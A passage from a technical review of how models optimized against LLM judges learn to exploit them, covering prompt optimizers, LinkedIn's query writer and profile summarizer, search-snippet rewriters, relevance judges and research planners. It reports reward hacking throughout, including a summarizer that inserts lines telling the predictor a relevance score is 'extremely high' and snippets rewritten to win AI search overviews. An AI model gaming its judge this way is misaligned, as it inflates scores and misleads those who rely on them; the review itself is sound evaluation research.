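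The final test used 2,541 new questions. The table shows the change in score from the original prompt, in points out of 100.

| Frozen model | Lenient training judge, scored by lenient | Lenient training judge, scored by strict | Strict training judge, scored by strict | Strict training judge, scored by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +5.45 | +7.17 | +3.40 | +2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.20 | +3.50 | +2.79 | +1.00 |
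| gpt-oss-120b | +6.51 | +3.92 | +4.72 | +3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.74 | +12.06 | +5.97 | +5.77 |

When scored by the judge used in training, every prompt gained between 2.79 and 6.74 points. The prompts also gained under the other judge, and these gains were larger for prompts trained with the lenient judge and scored by the strict one than for the reverse. Because the two judges use different scales, comparing both prompts under the same judge is fairer. In those comparisons, the prompt trained with the lenient judge scored higher in seven of eight cases, including for three of the four models when the strict judge did the scoring.

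Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the kind of feedback each judge gave. The strict judge's feedback was mostly about things an answer shouldn't have contained, which led to prompts full of restrictions. The lenient judge's feedback was mostly about omissions, which led to flexible outlines that suit many questions. They advise developers to optimize with a lenient judge.

The prompts support this only in part. Some of the strict judge's prompts do contain rules that fit only a few questions. One has special instructions for the taxation of general partnerships. Another has an instruction not to stray from "defamation under Art. 303 StGB", which is a legal mistake, since that article of the Swiss Criminal Code covers false accusation. The prompt with this mistake still gained almost 6 points with either judge. But the strict judge's prompt for gpt-oss-120b sorts questions into types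 and sets out a four-part answer, much like the outlines credited to the lenient judge, and one of the lenient judge's prompts has narrow advice about notaries' duties.

The lenient judge's prompt for gpt-oss-20b sorts questions into three types and gives a numbered outline for two of them. It also requires answers in German, whereas the original prompt required the language of the question. If the model followed this instruction, it answered English questions in German. Yet this prompt gained 5.45 points with one judge and 7.17 with the other, and the study reports gains in both languages.

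The study used only one judge of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of leniency from other differences between Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. The large test set makes the scores precise, but with a single random seed, the study doesn't show how much the prompts would vary if the optimization ran again. Qwen3-32B, the lenient judge, was also one of the four frozen models, so it might have favored its own answers. There is little sign of that, since it gained less than the other three models when it judged itself.

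For Qwen3-32B, Elganayni and colleagues also tried a combined judge that used the lowest score any judge gave. The combined score rose by only 0.79 points, from 45.15 to 45.94, which is within the margin of error. Scored separately, the resulting prompt gained 0.99 points with the lenient judge and lost 0.78 with the strict one. The researchers suggest that the judges' comments called for conflicting changes to the prompt. The scores fit that explanation, because the combined score started more than ten points below even the strict judge's average, so the judges must often have disagreed about which answers were weak. This was one run with one model, so it doesn't show that combined judges generally produce small gains.

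### Did the legal answers improve?

Elganayni and colleagues believe that they did. They read the answers to ten questions with the largest gains and found that the new ones restated the facts, identified the relevant law and worked through the problem as law schools in the German tradition teach. The old answers were notably weak. In one case, the original prompt had steered the model away from the applicable law, and the new prompt no longer did so.

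Some real improvement is plausible. The original prompt told the model to cite only "identified considerations" and to state when it had none, although the model received only the question. A model that took this literally could have given up on questions it could answer. Removing such an instruction would help under any judge, which would explain why the gains transferred.

But the ten questions are weak evidence about the other 2,531. They were chosen for having the largest gains, which favors cases where the old answer happened to be bad and almost any new answer would look better. All ten new answers were also longer, and the judges didn't mark them down even when they remarked on the length. A well-organized answer can also seem legally plausible but reach the wrong conclusion.

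The study reports no blind grading by legal experts, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain was real. Agreement between the two judges isn't enough to tell either, because the preambles of Alazraki and colleagues also raised scores from judges not used in training while human ratings stayed flat. Law examiners could grade a random sample of paired old and new answers without knowing which prompt produced each one. Even a hundred such pairs would be better evidence than the ten selected ones.

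### Prompt hacking on IFEval-Hard

Optimizers can also meet written criteria in ways the user wouldn't want. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) call this "prompt hacking" in *PrefPO*. They found it while testing their optimizer of the same name. Its judge compares outputs from two prompts without seeing the prompts, chooses the better output and explains why. Another model then uses the explanation to revise the losing prompt.

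The test used IFEval-Hard, a set of 148 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. GPT-4o had failed each request at least once in 20 attempts. PrefPO and *TextGrad* rewrote each request separately, with GPT-5 writing the feedback and the revisions. All 20 attempts passed for 84.5% of the requests with *TextGrad*'s final prompts and for 82.4% with PrefPO's, a difference well within the margin of error.

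Many of the new prompts were stricter than the originals. The optimizer might lower a 300-word limit to 200, and it changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". Some prompts added bans on particular words. One request asked for a poem about two people meeting in a coffee shop, ending with a set question. *TextGrad* turned it into about 4,000 characters of instructions that forbade apostrophes, contractions and accented letters anywhere in the poem.

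Singhal and colleagues counted such cases by having GPT-4.1 compare each prompt with the criteria and taking the majority of three verdicts. The table includes a variant of PrefPO in which the reviser is told to change as little as possible.

| Prompts | Flagged as hacking | Passed all 20 attempts | Length compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched originals | 12.8% | 0% | 1× |
| PrefPO, minimal changes | 31% | 75.7% | 2.2× |
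| PrefPO | 37% | 82.4% | 4.7× |
| *TextGrad* | 86% | 84.5% | 14.7× |

These hacks exploit the stated criteria, not a judge's hidden preferences. A 200-word answer does satisfy a 300-word limit, and a careful person might also leave a margin. The prompt does harm by ruling out good answers that the user would have accepted. Singhal and colleagues argue that this lowers quality, but they didn't measure the loss.

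An LLM judge also did the flagging, and people didn't check its verdicts. It flagged one original request for specifying a reply in English, which wasn't among the listed criteria. Its instructions told it to count any unnecessary restriction on format, however slight, but to ignore restrictions on content. Longer prompts also give it more lines to flag, and *TextGrad*'s were about three times as long as PrefPO's. The gap between 86% and 37% is large enough that *TextGrad* probably did add more restrictions, but the rates depend heavily on how the judge defined a hack.

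### Repeated self-revision

A model can exploit a judge even when no prompt is being revised. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed this with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model scored an essay and suggested changes, a second copy rewrote it, and they repeated this for five rounds. People with a background in the humanities then graded the essays with the same rubric, without seeing the conversation or more than one version of an essay.

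With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising for grammar and punctuation, but the human ratings for depth, detail and style levelled off or declined. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human ratings rose in the later rounds.

The gap depended on the earlier conversation rather than on the judge's general preferences. When a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 graded the same essays one at a time, its scores stayed close to the human ratings. Pan and colleagues then varied whether the author and the judge each saw one previous round or three. The scores diverged from the human ratings when both saw the same number of rounds, and diverged more with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history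 leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) later reported a related weakness in judges that have no reference answer. Self-play, in which a model improves by training against its own outputs, produced answers that convinced such a judge without being correct. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it only read them, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. In both studies, the judge was less reliable after reading material from the model it was judging. Having the judge answer first requires a question it can answer itself, so this remedy would help less with an essay than with a mathematics problem.

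Developers now use written feedback to optimize much larger systems. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tested prompts for a research agent on topics that the optimizer hadn't seen. The gain appeared in all three independent runs, so overfitting to the training topics or a lucky run is unlikely to explain it. The gain could still come from exploiting judge biases, because a single verifier from one provider rescored the results used to test transfer, and the team had validated the training judge only on a small scale. Even after optimization, factual support was the agent's weakest area, averaging 0.62 out of 1, with 59 of 200 tasks below 0.5.

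## Query writers and retrievers

A query writer sends its text to a search engine instead of a language model, and a retriever writes no text, so neither can ask for an answer with headings. Both can still learn to raise a judge's scores without finding anything more useful. The LinkedIn system described earlier is the best-documented example of a query writer doing this. For retrievers, almost all the evidence comes from judges' biases and from rankings that researchers built by hand.

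### LinkedIn's job-search queries

Liu and colleagues wanted their model to turn each member's profile into a "portable" query. Such a query names a role, and perhaps a seniority level or a field, but omits details specific to the member, such as an employer, a city or job dates. A query full of those details describes the member instead of finding suitable jobs.

The query writer is a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the training judge is a Qwen3 model with 8 billion. The rubric's five criteria are understanding of the member, role and seniority, location, portability, and conciseness. The judge marks each one pass, partial or fail. Fixed rules turn the marks into the score, which the training program rescales to between −1 and +1.

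An early rubric didn't penalize copying from the profile. Training on it with GRPO produced queries that copied the profile and averaged 106 characters, up from 14 before training. The training judge put 83% of these queries in the lowest tier when it regraded them under the later rubric. The main fault was that the early rubric left out something the developers cared about.

Liu and colleagues then added a copying penalty to the rubric and tried four reinforcement learning algorithms: GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ and PPO. RLOO resembles GRPO but doesn't divide by the spread of the scores. REINFORCE++ compares each query with the average of the whole batch, and PPO trains a second network to predict the reward. The team also trained a version with GRPO and the copying rule mentioned earlier, which gave the lowest reward to any query with six consecutive words or a date range from the profile,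 whatever score the judge would have given.

The held-out judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 1,000 test queries, and the training judge scored all of the roughly 50,000. Changes from the starting model are in parentheses.

| Version | Training judge | Held-out judge | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.282 | 0.595 | 14.1 |
| GRPO with copying rule | 0.548 (+0.27) | 0.706 (+0.11) | 17.2 |
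| REINFORCE++ | 0.524 (+0.24) | 0.702 (+0.11) | 16.7 |
| RLOO | 0.525 (+0.24) | 0.688 (+0.09) | 17.2 |
| PPO | 0.389 (+0.11) | 0.612 (+0.02) | 18.3 |
| GRPO | 0.374 (+0.09) | 0.559 (−0.04) | 17.1 |
| GRPO, early rubric | −0.815 (−1.10) | −0.646 (−1.24) | 105.9 |

In GRPO training without the rule, the training judge's score rose while the held-out judge's fell, which is the pattern expected from exploitation. Both scores rose when the rule was used.

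### How much of the gain was real

The best version gained 0.265 on the training judge's scores and 0.111 on the held-out judge's. Liu and colleagues conclude that the training judge inflated the improvement by a factor of 2.4.

That factor reflects more than the training judge's bias, because the held-out judge also used a different rubric. That rubric had a sixth criterion, which penalizes overly general queries and refusals to suggest a query when the profile names a clear role. The query writer's training didn't include this criterion, so the query writer could have gained less under the held-out judge even if the training judge had no bias. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the two effects. They add, without figures, that Llama gave broadly similar results with the training rubric.

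The two judges' average scores also started at different levels. The held-out judge's average was 0.595 out of a maximum of 1, leaving room for a gain of 0.405, while the training judge's left room for 0.718. The best version achieved 27% of the possible gain on the held-out judge's scores and 37% on the training judge's, which puts the inflation at a factor of about 1.4. Neither calculation is clearly right, because a point may not represent the same improvement on both judges' scales. Having each judge score the same 1,000 queries with both rubrics would show how much of the difference comes from the rubric.

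The study also lacks a gold measure. It defines a portable query as one that finds jobs the member is qualified for, but it reports no human ratings and no test that ran the queries and checked the jobs. Some developers do run searches during training. *Relevance Matters*, a 2026 paper on the Chinese retailer JD, describes a query rewriter trained with GRPO on feedback from an offline copy of the search engine. Part of the reward still comes from a relevance model, which can also make mistakes.

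### Is GRPO unusually vulnerable?

Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO is uniquely sensitive to false rewards because it divides by the spread of each group's scores, but their results don't establish this. They contrast GRPO with RLOO and REINFORCE++, which did well without the copying rule.

They report one run of each version. The held-out judge's margin of error, about 0.03 either way, accounts for the choice of test queries but not for variation between training runs. GRPO's fall of 0.036 is barely larger than that margin. Its gap of 0.129 below RLOO is much too large to come from the choice of test queries, but it could still come from one unlucky training run.

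PPO did almost as badly, even though it doesn't compare queries within a group. Its training score rose by 0.11, but its held-out score rose by only 0.02. If a poor held-out result is a sign of vulnerability, both PPO and GRPO show it.

Liu and colleagues report a copying rate of 0% for RLOO and REINFORCE++ but give no figure for GRPO without the rule, so it is also unclear how much its queries copied. GRPO's queries averaged 17 characters with or without the rule, and six English words usually take up 30 or more, so few of the final queries can have contained six copied words. The rule may have helped by blocking copies early in training, or the run with the rule may have gone better by chance.

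GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which magnifies small errors but not large ones. If three of a profile's four queries score the same and the fourth scores higher, GRPO gives the fourth an advantage of 1.5, whether the margin is 0.5 or 2 on the reward scale. RLOO gives it an advantage equal to the margin. RLOO could therefore reinforce a copied query more strongly than GRPO does when the judge wrongly gives that query top marks.

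Repeated runs of every algorithm, with and without the rule, would settle the question. Until then, the rule seems a sensible precaution with any of them, since it takes almost no effort to apply.

### A profile summarizer rewarded for predictions

Another LinkedIn system took its reward from a model whose predictions could be checked against what members did. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write a short summary of a member's profile, applications and searches. A larger frozen model read the summary and a new job posting, then predicted whether the member had applied. In the simplest version, the summarizer received a reward of 1 if the prediction matched LinkedIn's records and 0 if it didn't.

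This reward is less subjective than a rubric, but the summarizer still learned to exploit it. Its summaries grew so quickly that the team stopped one run early. Asking for two or three sentences slowed the growth, and a length penalty stopped it at around 150 tokens. The penalty rises with the square of the excess, so a 250-token summary loses 0.1 points and one of about 470 tokens loses a full point, as much as a correct prediction earns.

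The summarizer also added paragraphs to steer the frozen model, such as a ranked list of jobs the member might like. Some of these lists had little basis in the member's data. Arora and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any summary with more than one paragraph. They note that the lists might be useful in themselves, but LinkedIn couldn't check them for every member.

The worst exploitation came from a reward based on the frozen model's confidence:

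*R* = log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no) if the member applied, and the negative of this if not, limited to the range −4 to +6

Under this reward, one summary called the member highly relevant to any job in three broad categories and added, "The relevance score for these job types is extremely high." That sentence is more an instruction to the predictor than a description of the member. Arora and colleagues explain that the reward favors decisive, confidence-raising information over subtler details.

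The limits on the reward may also have contributed. Members had applied in half of the training examples. A summary that always made the frozen model extremely confident of a yes would score +6 half the time and −4 the other half, for an average of +1, while one that left the model undecided would score 0. The reward therefore favors extreme confidence even when it is right only half the time. This is an inference from the published formula, and the team didn't test it.

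GPT-o1 rated the summaries from the confidence reward 84.7% for accuracy and 75% for conciseness, and those from the simpler reward 89.5% and 94%.

Unlike the query study, this one has evidence from outside the training loop that the model learned something useful once its reward exploits were limited. LinkedIn's production model predicted members' responses to jobs better with summaries from the summarizer trained on the simpler reward than with its usual text features. Its AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.743 to 0.769, while summaries from a model that was only prompted left it at 0.743. In a two-week live test, members applied for 1.2% more jobs when the search ranking used the trained summaries.

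### Search snippets written for an AI overview

An upstream component can also belong to someone outside the pipeline, such as a shop that wants an AI system to cite its page. Smirnov (2026), in *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model to rewrite snippets, the short descriptions that appear with search results. A small GPT model was given 7 to 10 results for a shopping query and selected the three most relevant. The rewriter received a reward when its snippet was among them.

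When snippets had no length limit, the first exploit the rewriter learned was again to make its own snippet longer than the others. Smirnov then added a reward for short snippets, because search engines limit their length.

Even with this restriction, training raised the reward when GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-5 nano made the selection, but not when GPT-5 mini did. GPT-5 mini's choices depended more on the web addresses, which the rewriter couldn't change. Smirnov considers this the likely reason but doesn't rule out a weakness in the training method. Smirnov also concludes that a snippet's success depends on how it compares with the others, so there may be no style that always wins.

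The final test used 90 new queries, but GPT-4.1 nano, which had supplied the reward, again made most of the selections. The test shows little about full-scale commercial overviews. Nobody checked whether the rewritten snippets were accurate. In one example, the selecting model had not chosen a Walmart listing for Starbucks gift cards in any of seven trials. It chose the listing after the rewriter added "ready for delivery or in-store pick-up", a detail found in Best Buy's competing snippet but not in Walmart's original. The claim may have been true of Walmart too, but the reward didn't depend on its accuracy.

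### Do relevance judges favor rankers built from language models?

A retriever or reranker can only choose and order existing documents, so to exploit a judge it has to find documents that the judge overrates. The judge is usually a relevance judge, a language model that reads a query and a passage and grades the passage, often from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Developers combine these grades into a score for the whole ranking, commonly NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to documents near the top.

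Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested whether LLM judges favor rankers that are also LLMs. They used two public sets of search queries with human relevance labels. For comparison, they built "oracle" rankings by sorting the same documents by their human labels, then made worse versions by swapping documents. The table shows NDCG for the first ten results on the 2019 queries.

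| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a fine-tuned reranker | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing pairs of documents | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Oracle with a top and a bottom document swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored all seven language-model rankers above every oracle ranking, reversing the order from human judgments for most of them. Balog and colleagues call this a substantial bias. It extends beyond rankers built on models related to the judge, because it also favors RankT5, which uses a much older model.

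However, the oracles have an unfair advantage when people do the grading, because they follow the human labels exactly, including any mistakes. If an assessor overlooked a good passage, a language-model ranker and a language-model judge might both correctly rate it highly, and the study would count their agreement as bias. Having people relabel the disputed documents would show how often this happened.

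The team found no similar preference for text written by AI. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the documents in 4,000 query-document pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the rewritten versions, if anything, slightly lower grades. The apparent bias therefore concerns which documents a ranker selects, not their style.

Self-preference is easier to see when the same model both ranks and judges. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) used eight rerankers to judge their own and each other's rankings. Each tended to score its own ranking highest, followed by those of closely related models. For both the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of RankLLaMA, each version scored its own ranking highest and the other's second. Judges from two older families also rated a family of reasoning rerankers far below their own families, in some cases close to plain keyword search.

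### What relevance judges overrate

Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, compared nine language models with human assessors, who had marked 33% of the passages relevant. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o marked 32%, GPT-4 marked 53%, Claude 3 Opus marked 61%, and Command R+, the judge that Alazraki and colleagues used, marked 84%.

Uniform leniency does little harm when training compares documents with each other, but GPT-4 was more lenient toward passages that shared more words with the query. The passages it wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected. The team then generated passages of 100 random words and inserted the query into each. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of them perfectly relevant. More detailed prompts reduced the problem, and GPT-4o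 was largely unaffected.

Ordinary collections are unlikely to contain passages of random words, so a more realistic test inserted the query into real passages that both people and the model had judged irrelevant. GPT-4 raised the grades of more of these passages, but mostly from 0 to 1. Many retrievers already favor documents that share words with the query, so such passages have a high propensity, in the terms used earlier, and are a plausible target for a trained retriever.

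Newer judges have the same weakness to varying degrees. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found that inserting the query raised false acceptances from 22% to 27% for gpt-oss-20b and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B. According to *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), lengthening a passage without changing its meaning tended to raise the grades of barely relevant passages but could lower those of highly relevant ones. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of Portuguese-language search, every language model gave fewer "irrelevant" labels than any human annotator.

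Alaofi and colleagues warn that such errors could bias rankers trained on the judges' labels, but they didn't train one to find out.

### Rankings built to suit the judge

The best evidence of what happens when a ranking system uses the judge comes from TREC, a long-running evaluation program organized by the US standards agency NIST. Teams submit rankings, called runs, and human assessors label the documents. In 2024 the organizers also used UMBRELA, an automatic relevance judge. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on 77 runs from 19 teams in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. The two methods ordered the runs so similarly that the researchers proposed replacing the human labels with UMBRELA's.

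Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagree in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, pointing out that obviously weak systems make agreement look better than it is. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.89 overall but only 0.56 among the 15 best runs. Researchers who want to show progress need to distinguish between the best systems.

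One team also submitted a run designed to exploit automatic judging. It pooled documents from 15 earlier rankings and had GPT-4o grade and compare them, without using UMBRELA itself. The run placed 5th under the automatic judge and 28th under the human assessors.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA to reorder its results. Human scores went up for nearly all systems, so UMBRELA was useful for reranking. But its scores no longer showed which systems were best. Among the top 60, τ fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, so the UMBRELA and human scores ranked seven of the ten pairs in opposite orders. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human judges.

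This is the case described at the start, in which a system improves but its score overstates the improvement. People had labelled documents for only 27 queries, so the exact order of the top systems is uncertain. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 0.2 in twelve systems, although UMBRELA's general leniency may explain part of it.

*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to a system that retrieves documents and writes a report with citations. The automatic judge checked whether the report covered a human-written list of key facts and whether each citation supported its sentence. When the system knew the list and used the judge's own prompts to discard weak sentences, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure. Dietz and colleagues regard those scores as artifacts.

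A later test didn't require access to the hidden list. In one part of TREC 2025, discarding sentences that failed the judge's citation check raised the automatic citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored about the same. In another part, human annotators gave the team's methods scores from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but people still saw differences between methods where the automatic scores were close to their ceiling. The filter may also have improved the citations, since one team member who compared two reports found the filtered one's citations more faithful.

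### When one model labels the data and grades the result

Evaluation can become circular even when no one is trying to exploit a judge. A developer without human labels may train a retriever on documents labeled by a language model, then use the same language model to grade the retriever.

Suppose a user of the gardening assistant searches for "my basil keeps dying". One passage explains root rot in potted herbs without using any of those words. Another repeats the complaint several times but gives no cause. If the model wrongly labels only the second passage relevant, the retriever learns to prefer passages like it. At the test, the model makes the same mistake on new queries and counts the retriever's errors as successes, so the retriever scores higher the more closely it has learned the mistake.

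The simulation by Clarke and Dietz reorders documents by the judge's own labels, as a retriever would if it had learned them perfectly, so it approximates the extreme case. A real retriever learns the labels only in part, so its score would probably be inflated less. The simulation also suggests that a model's labels can be worth training on even when the same model shouldn't grade the result. Grading with a different model may not help much, because Balog and colleagues' findings suggest that language models often favor the same documents.

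### Has a trained retriever been caught exploiting a judge?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have shown a retriever or reranker learning to exploit an LLM judge's rewards. The TREC runs used a judge to select documents, but nobody trained a retriever on the judge's scores and then compared the result with human labels. The claim that training would produce the same effect is inferred from those runs, the known biases of relevance judges, and what happened with prompts and queries.

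One reason for the gap may be that most trained rankers don't use such rewards. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes several rerankers trained with GRPO, whose rewards mostly come from fixed rules or ranking metrics. One exception, InteRank, gets its reward from a language model that reasons before scoring.

Retrievers have been harder to train with reinforcement learning because they choose from millions of documents. *Aligning Dense Retrievers with LLM Utility via Distillation* (2026) avoids it for that reason. It trains a reward model to estimate how useful each document is to the model that writes the answer, then trains the retriever to imitate those estimates. The retriever can still pick up the reward model's mistakes, but imitation training doesn't search for new ones.

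That obstacle is shrinking. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) introduces RELER, a method that works on embeddings, the lists of numbers retrievers use to compare queries with documents. RELER tries variations of an embedding, scores the documents or final answers each one leads to, and reinforces the better variations. If an LLM judge supplied those scores, a retriever could find the judge's weaknesses by trial and error, much as a prompt rewriter does.

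Testing this would take less new work than most experiments in this field. Researchers could train a reranker on a relevance judge's grades and track its score on TREC queries that already have human labels. They would still need some new labels, because the trained reranker may find documents that no assessor has read. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, the 2026 comparison of rerankers, people had labelled at least 96% of the top ten results from the smaller RankLLaMA but only 76% to 85% of those from a reasoning reranker. Treating unlabelled documents as irrelevant, as such tests often do, could make a real improvement look like exploitation.

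## Planners

A planner turns a request into steps that another model, or a set of tools, carries out. Developers can reward it for a judge's score for the plan or for the result of carrying the plan out. In one study of research plans, the training judge's scores kept rising after they had stopped agreeing with a stronger judge's scores. No published study appears to show this in a pipeline where a frozen model carries out the plan.

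### Judging a plan and carrying it out

Suppose the gardening assistant can search the web but can't ask the user questions. Its planner receives the message "my basil keeps dying" and could write any of these plans, which are made up for illustration.

| Plan | If a judge reads the plan | If a frozen model carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Ask how often the user waters, have them check the roots, then treat the confirmed cause. | High score, since a careful gardener would do this | The model can't ask anything, so it guesses. |
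| Search for the usual causes, list the signs of each, and give a remedy for each. | Middling score, since the plan is rather generic | The user gets a useful answer. |
| Explain that overwatering has rotted the roots, then describe how to repot the plant. | Low score, if the judge notices that the planner has already decided on a cause | The answer is clear and confident but may be wrong. |

The first plan reads well but fails because the judge has no information about what the executor (the model that carries out the plan) can do. The third plan gives the executor an answer, one of the routes to exploitation described earlier.

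*Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a flawed plan that a reader might easily approve. The task was to write a program that counts vowels, with "y" counting only at the end of a word. One planner listed "y" among the ordinary vowels and then added a separate rule for a final "y", so a program that followed the plan would count a final "y" twice.

Carrying out every plan during training can be slow or impossible, especially if the plan is for a medical study. The results can also mislead. In the coding study by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, the planner had learned to cheat on software tests, which are a form of execution. In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider rewards based on observable evidence, such as a changed web address, easier to audit than preference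 ratings, but they don't assume that such rewards are impossible to game.

### Research plans graded by a frozen model

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans. Other language models extracted a research goal and ten rubric items from each of 6,872 machine-learning papers. The planner saw only the goal. A frozen copy of the starting model graded each plan using the rubric and a reference solution.

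The judge marked a rubric item as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting money or effort. The reward was the share of items satisfied, minus 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words or had the wrong format. The team added the word limit because plans had grown much longer in early runs.

Claude Sonnet 4, the held-out judge, graded plans with the same kind of rubric. At about step 120 of training, its scores began to diverge from the training judge's, which kept rising. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect was fooling the training judge. On cost and effort, the training judge's scores improved while Claude's got worse.

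The team therefore used the version from step 100 and had 25 machine-learning experts compare its plans with the starting model's. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 research goals, and all 25 experts together spent 225 hours.

| Question | Experts preferring the trained planner |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
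| Which proposes a more thorough investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which has the higher overall score? | 70.0% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps? | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, so training on the judge's scores improved the plans. But the experts confirmed Claude's warning about wasted effort. The training judge was poor at detecting unnecessary steps, and the planner added more of them. This looks like the mixed case described at the start of the report, real improvement with some exploitation. Thorough plans tend to need more steps, so this weakness in the judge may not explain the whole loss of feasibility.

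The experts rated no plans from after step 120, so the only evidence that scores and quality diverged there is Claude's judgments. Claude was not fully independent, because it had helped select the training examples and rubric items. A panel of three frontier models, including Claude, agreed only modestly with the experts on individual comparisons (kappa 0.30). The panel's averages are more trustworthy than its individual verdicts, but a held-out judge of this kind can't locate precisely where the divergence began.

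The stopping point mattered more because the team trained without a KL penalty, which left the main planner freer to drift toward whatever its judge overrated. In tests with a 4-billion-parameter planner, Claude judged that plans satisfied 29.7% of rubric items when the planner was trained without the penalty and 23.3% when it was trained with it. Removing the penalty helped, at least for 200 steps, and the team found no obvious reward hacking when they read the plans.

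The experts expected the trained planner's plans to lead to better outcomes, but nobody carried out the plans to check. A plan that is rated higher could do worse in practice if its extra steps exhaust a student's time or computing budget.

### A quality score that counts only if the plan helps

Han and colleagues combined the two kinds of reward. Their planner writes out its reasoning about a coding or mathematics problem, and a frozen executor uses that text to produce a program or an answer. A program then checks the result. The reward is:

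reward = 0.5 × result + 0.5 × quality × uplift

The result is the checking program's score. Quality is a score from 0 to 1 for the plan itself. Uplift is the executor's success rate over three attempts with the plan minus its success rate over three attempts without one.

If the executor solves a problem in one of three attempts without the plan and in all three with it, the uplift is 0.67, and a quality score of 0.9 adds 0.30 to the reward. A plan that doesn't change the executor's success rate adds nothing, however well it reads. If a plan lowers the success rate, a higher quality score increases the penalty.

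The quality score came from a reward model trained on 6,000 problems, each with one sound piece of reasoning and several versions that another model had deliberately damaged, for example by dropping a special case. On unseen arithmetic problems, the reward model scored the sound version above a damaged one 99% of the time.

To find out which parts of the reward mattered, the team trained coding planners on several variants of it. The planner and executor were both versions of Qwen2.5-7B. In one variant, an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model replaced the trained scorer and applied the same rubric. The table shows the share of coding problems solved.

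| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (untrained planner) | 50.49% |
| Result only | 52.28% |
| Result, plus quality without uplift | 51.55% |
| Quality × uplift only | 52.69% |
| Full reward, with the general judge scoring quality | 51.54% |
| Full reward, with the trained scorer | 54.89% |

Replacing the trained scorer with the general judge lowered the average from 54.89% to 51.54%, slightly below the planner trained on results alone. The benchmarks contain about 1,200 problems, so the drop is about 41 problems, and the gap between the general judge's planner and the results-only planner is only nine. That nine-problem gap could easily be due to chance. The drop of 41 is probably too large for that, although the results don't show how much scores would vary across repeated training runs.

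Han and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy, poorly calibrated scores. Their log suggests a simpler explanation, that the judge hardly distinguished between plans. It gave full marks to 573 of 600. When every plan for a problem gets full marks, the quality score has no effect, and the plans' rewards differ only by the executor's success. The experiment therefore shows that a judge that hardly distinguishes between plans is a worse source of reward than a scorer trained for the task.

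The published figures don't show that the planner exploited the judge, because they combine all 600 plans and so don't reveal whether the judge's scores rose during training. The planner may have learned to earn full marks, or the judge may have given them from the start. In that case there was almost nothing to exploit, because the scores could hardly go any higher.

The variant that added quality but not uplift to the reward comes closer to testing for exploitation. Half of its reward depended only on how the plan read, and the planner solved no more problems than one trained on results alone. This would be expected if it had learned to write plans that scored well without helping the executor. But the study doesn't report whether the quality scores rose, and the scorer's 99% accuracy was measured on arithmetic, not coding.

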